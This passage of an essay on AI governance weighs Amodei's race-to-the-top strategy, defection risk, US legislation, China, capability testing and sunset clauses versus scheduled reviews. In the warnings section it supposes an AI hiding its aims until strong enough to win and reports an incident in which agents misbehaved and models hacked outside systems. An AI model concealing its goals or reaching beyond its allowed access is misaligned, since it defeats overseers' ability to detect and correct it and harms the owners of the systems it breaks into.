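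Amodei's strategy has another difficulty. He hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a successful company makes good safety practices attractive to employees and customers, so that others copy them. But he admits that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that rivals will copy the haste as well as the safety practices. This does more harm than good if even the best safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei also agrees that a company can influence others without being first.

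Rivals may also break their promises. Amodei warns that a single company's defection could put the public at risk, so he wants a law. If each of the accord's six signatories had an independent 95% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all six would keep it would be only 74%.

A US law may be no easier to get. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority, but one expert quoted by Stanton expects Trump to veto any regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

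China is the other problem. Amodei would protect the American lead by restricting chip exports, blocking Chinese access to foreign data centres and guarding AI companies' secrets. He also describes possible agreements with rival powers, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

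The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* calls for wider participation from the start. It proposes a UN process on verification before the next major leap in capability, with a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. This process would give more countries a say, but it would not by itself make the United States or China accept inspectors.

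### Missed and ignored warnings

An if-then commitment does nothing if the danger gives no warning, for example because an AI hides its aims until it is strong enough to win. The OpenAI incident is some evidence that there would be warning, because the agents misbehaved openly while they could still do little damage. But we cannot tell from a few visible failures how many systems are hiding their aims.

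Tests can also miss an ability that a model already has. Karnofsky notes that a model may do much better with different prompts, extra training or more tools, so testers have to work hard to get its best performance. They can also overestimate its ability if it has memorised the answers to similar problems. He doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely.

Even a clear warning helps only if someone is willing to act on it. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company faces the most pressure to reinterpret a threshold once it has reached that threshold, because that is when it has the most to lose by stopping. Embedded evaluators might help by reporting a breach to people who do not profit from the release, but they cannot prevent a breach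 unless a regulator has the power to intervene.

Regulators would face hard judgements too. Amodei wants a well-defined process for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland thinks disputes are unavoidable because the science of measuring these risks is immature, but would still rather trust the government than let companies judge themselves. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Nobody would then have to decide how dangerous a particular model was, but the cap would slow safe research along with dangerous research.

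### Rules that expire

False alarms become more likely when companies test often. If a safe technology goes through ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A law that can only tighten would therefore tend to become stricter even if the technology was safe.

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, which puts the burden on those who want to keep it. A *scheduled review* makes officials examine the evidence by a set date, but leaves the rule in force if they do nothing.

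Sunset clauses do not guarantee a decision based on evidence, because legislators can renew a rule out of habit or let it expire because they are deadlocked. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave several new surveillance powers an expiry date, then made most of them permanent in 2006. Congress let the federal ban on some semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004.

The better choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose legislators are deadlocked when the date arrives. Let *x* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the harm from losing a rule that people need, and *K* the harm from keeping one that they do not. Letting the rule expire does less expected harm if:

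*x* < *K* / (*K* + *L*)

If losing a necessary rule would be nine times as harmful as keeping an unnecessary one, an expiry date is better only when the probability that the rule will still be necessary is below 10%. Keeping an unnecessary incident-reporting rule does little harm, so incident reporting suits a scheduled review. Keeping an unnecessary ban on training does much more harm, which strengthens the case for an expiry date. The law could relax the ban in stages to limit any sudden jump in AI capabilities from computing power and algorithms that had built up during the ban.

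Legislators can also write if-then commitments for loosening a rule. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the 60–90 day waiting period substantially. The same law could require the agency to shorten it to 30 days if outside testers found no serious problems in several successive models. A lack of problems would be hard to interpret, however, because the rule itself might have prevented them. The agency could shorten the wait for one group of lower-risk models first and compare their record with that of the other models.
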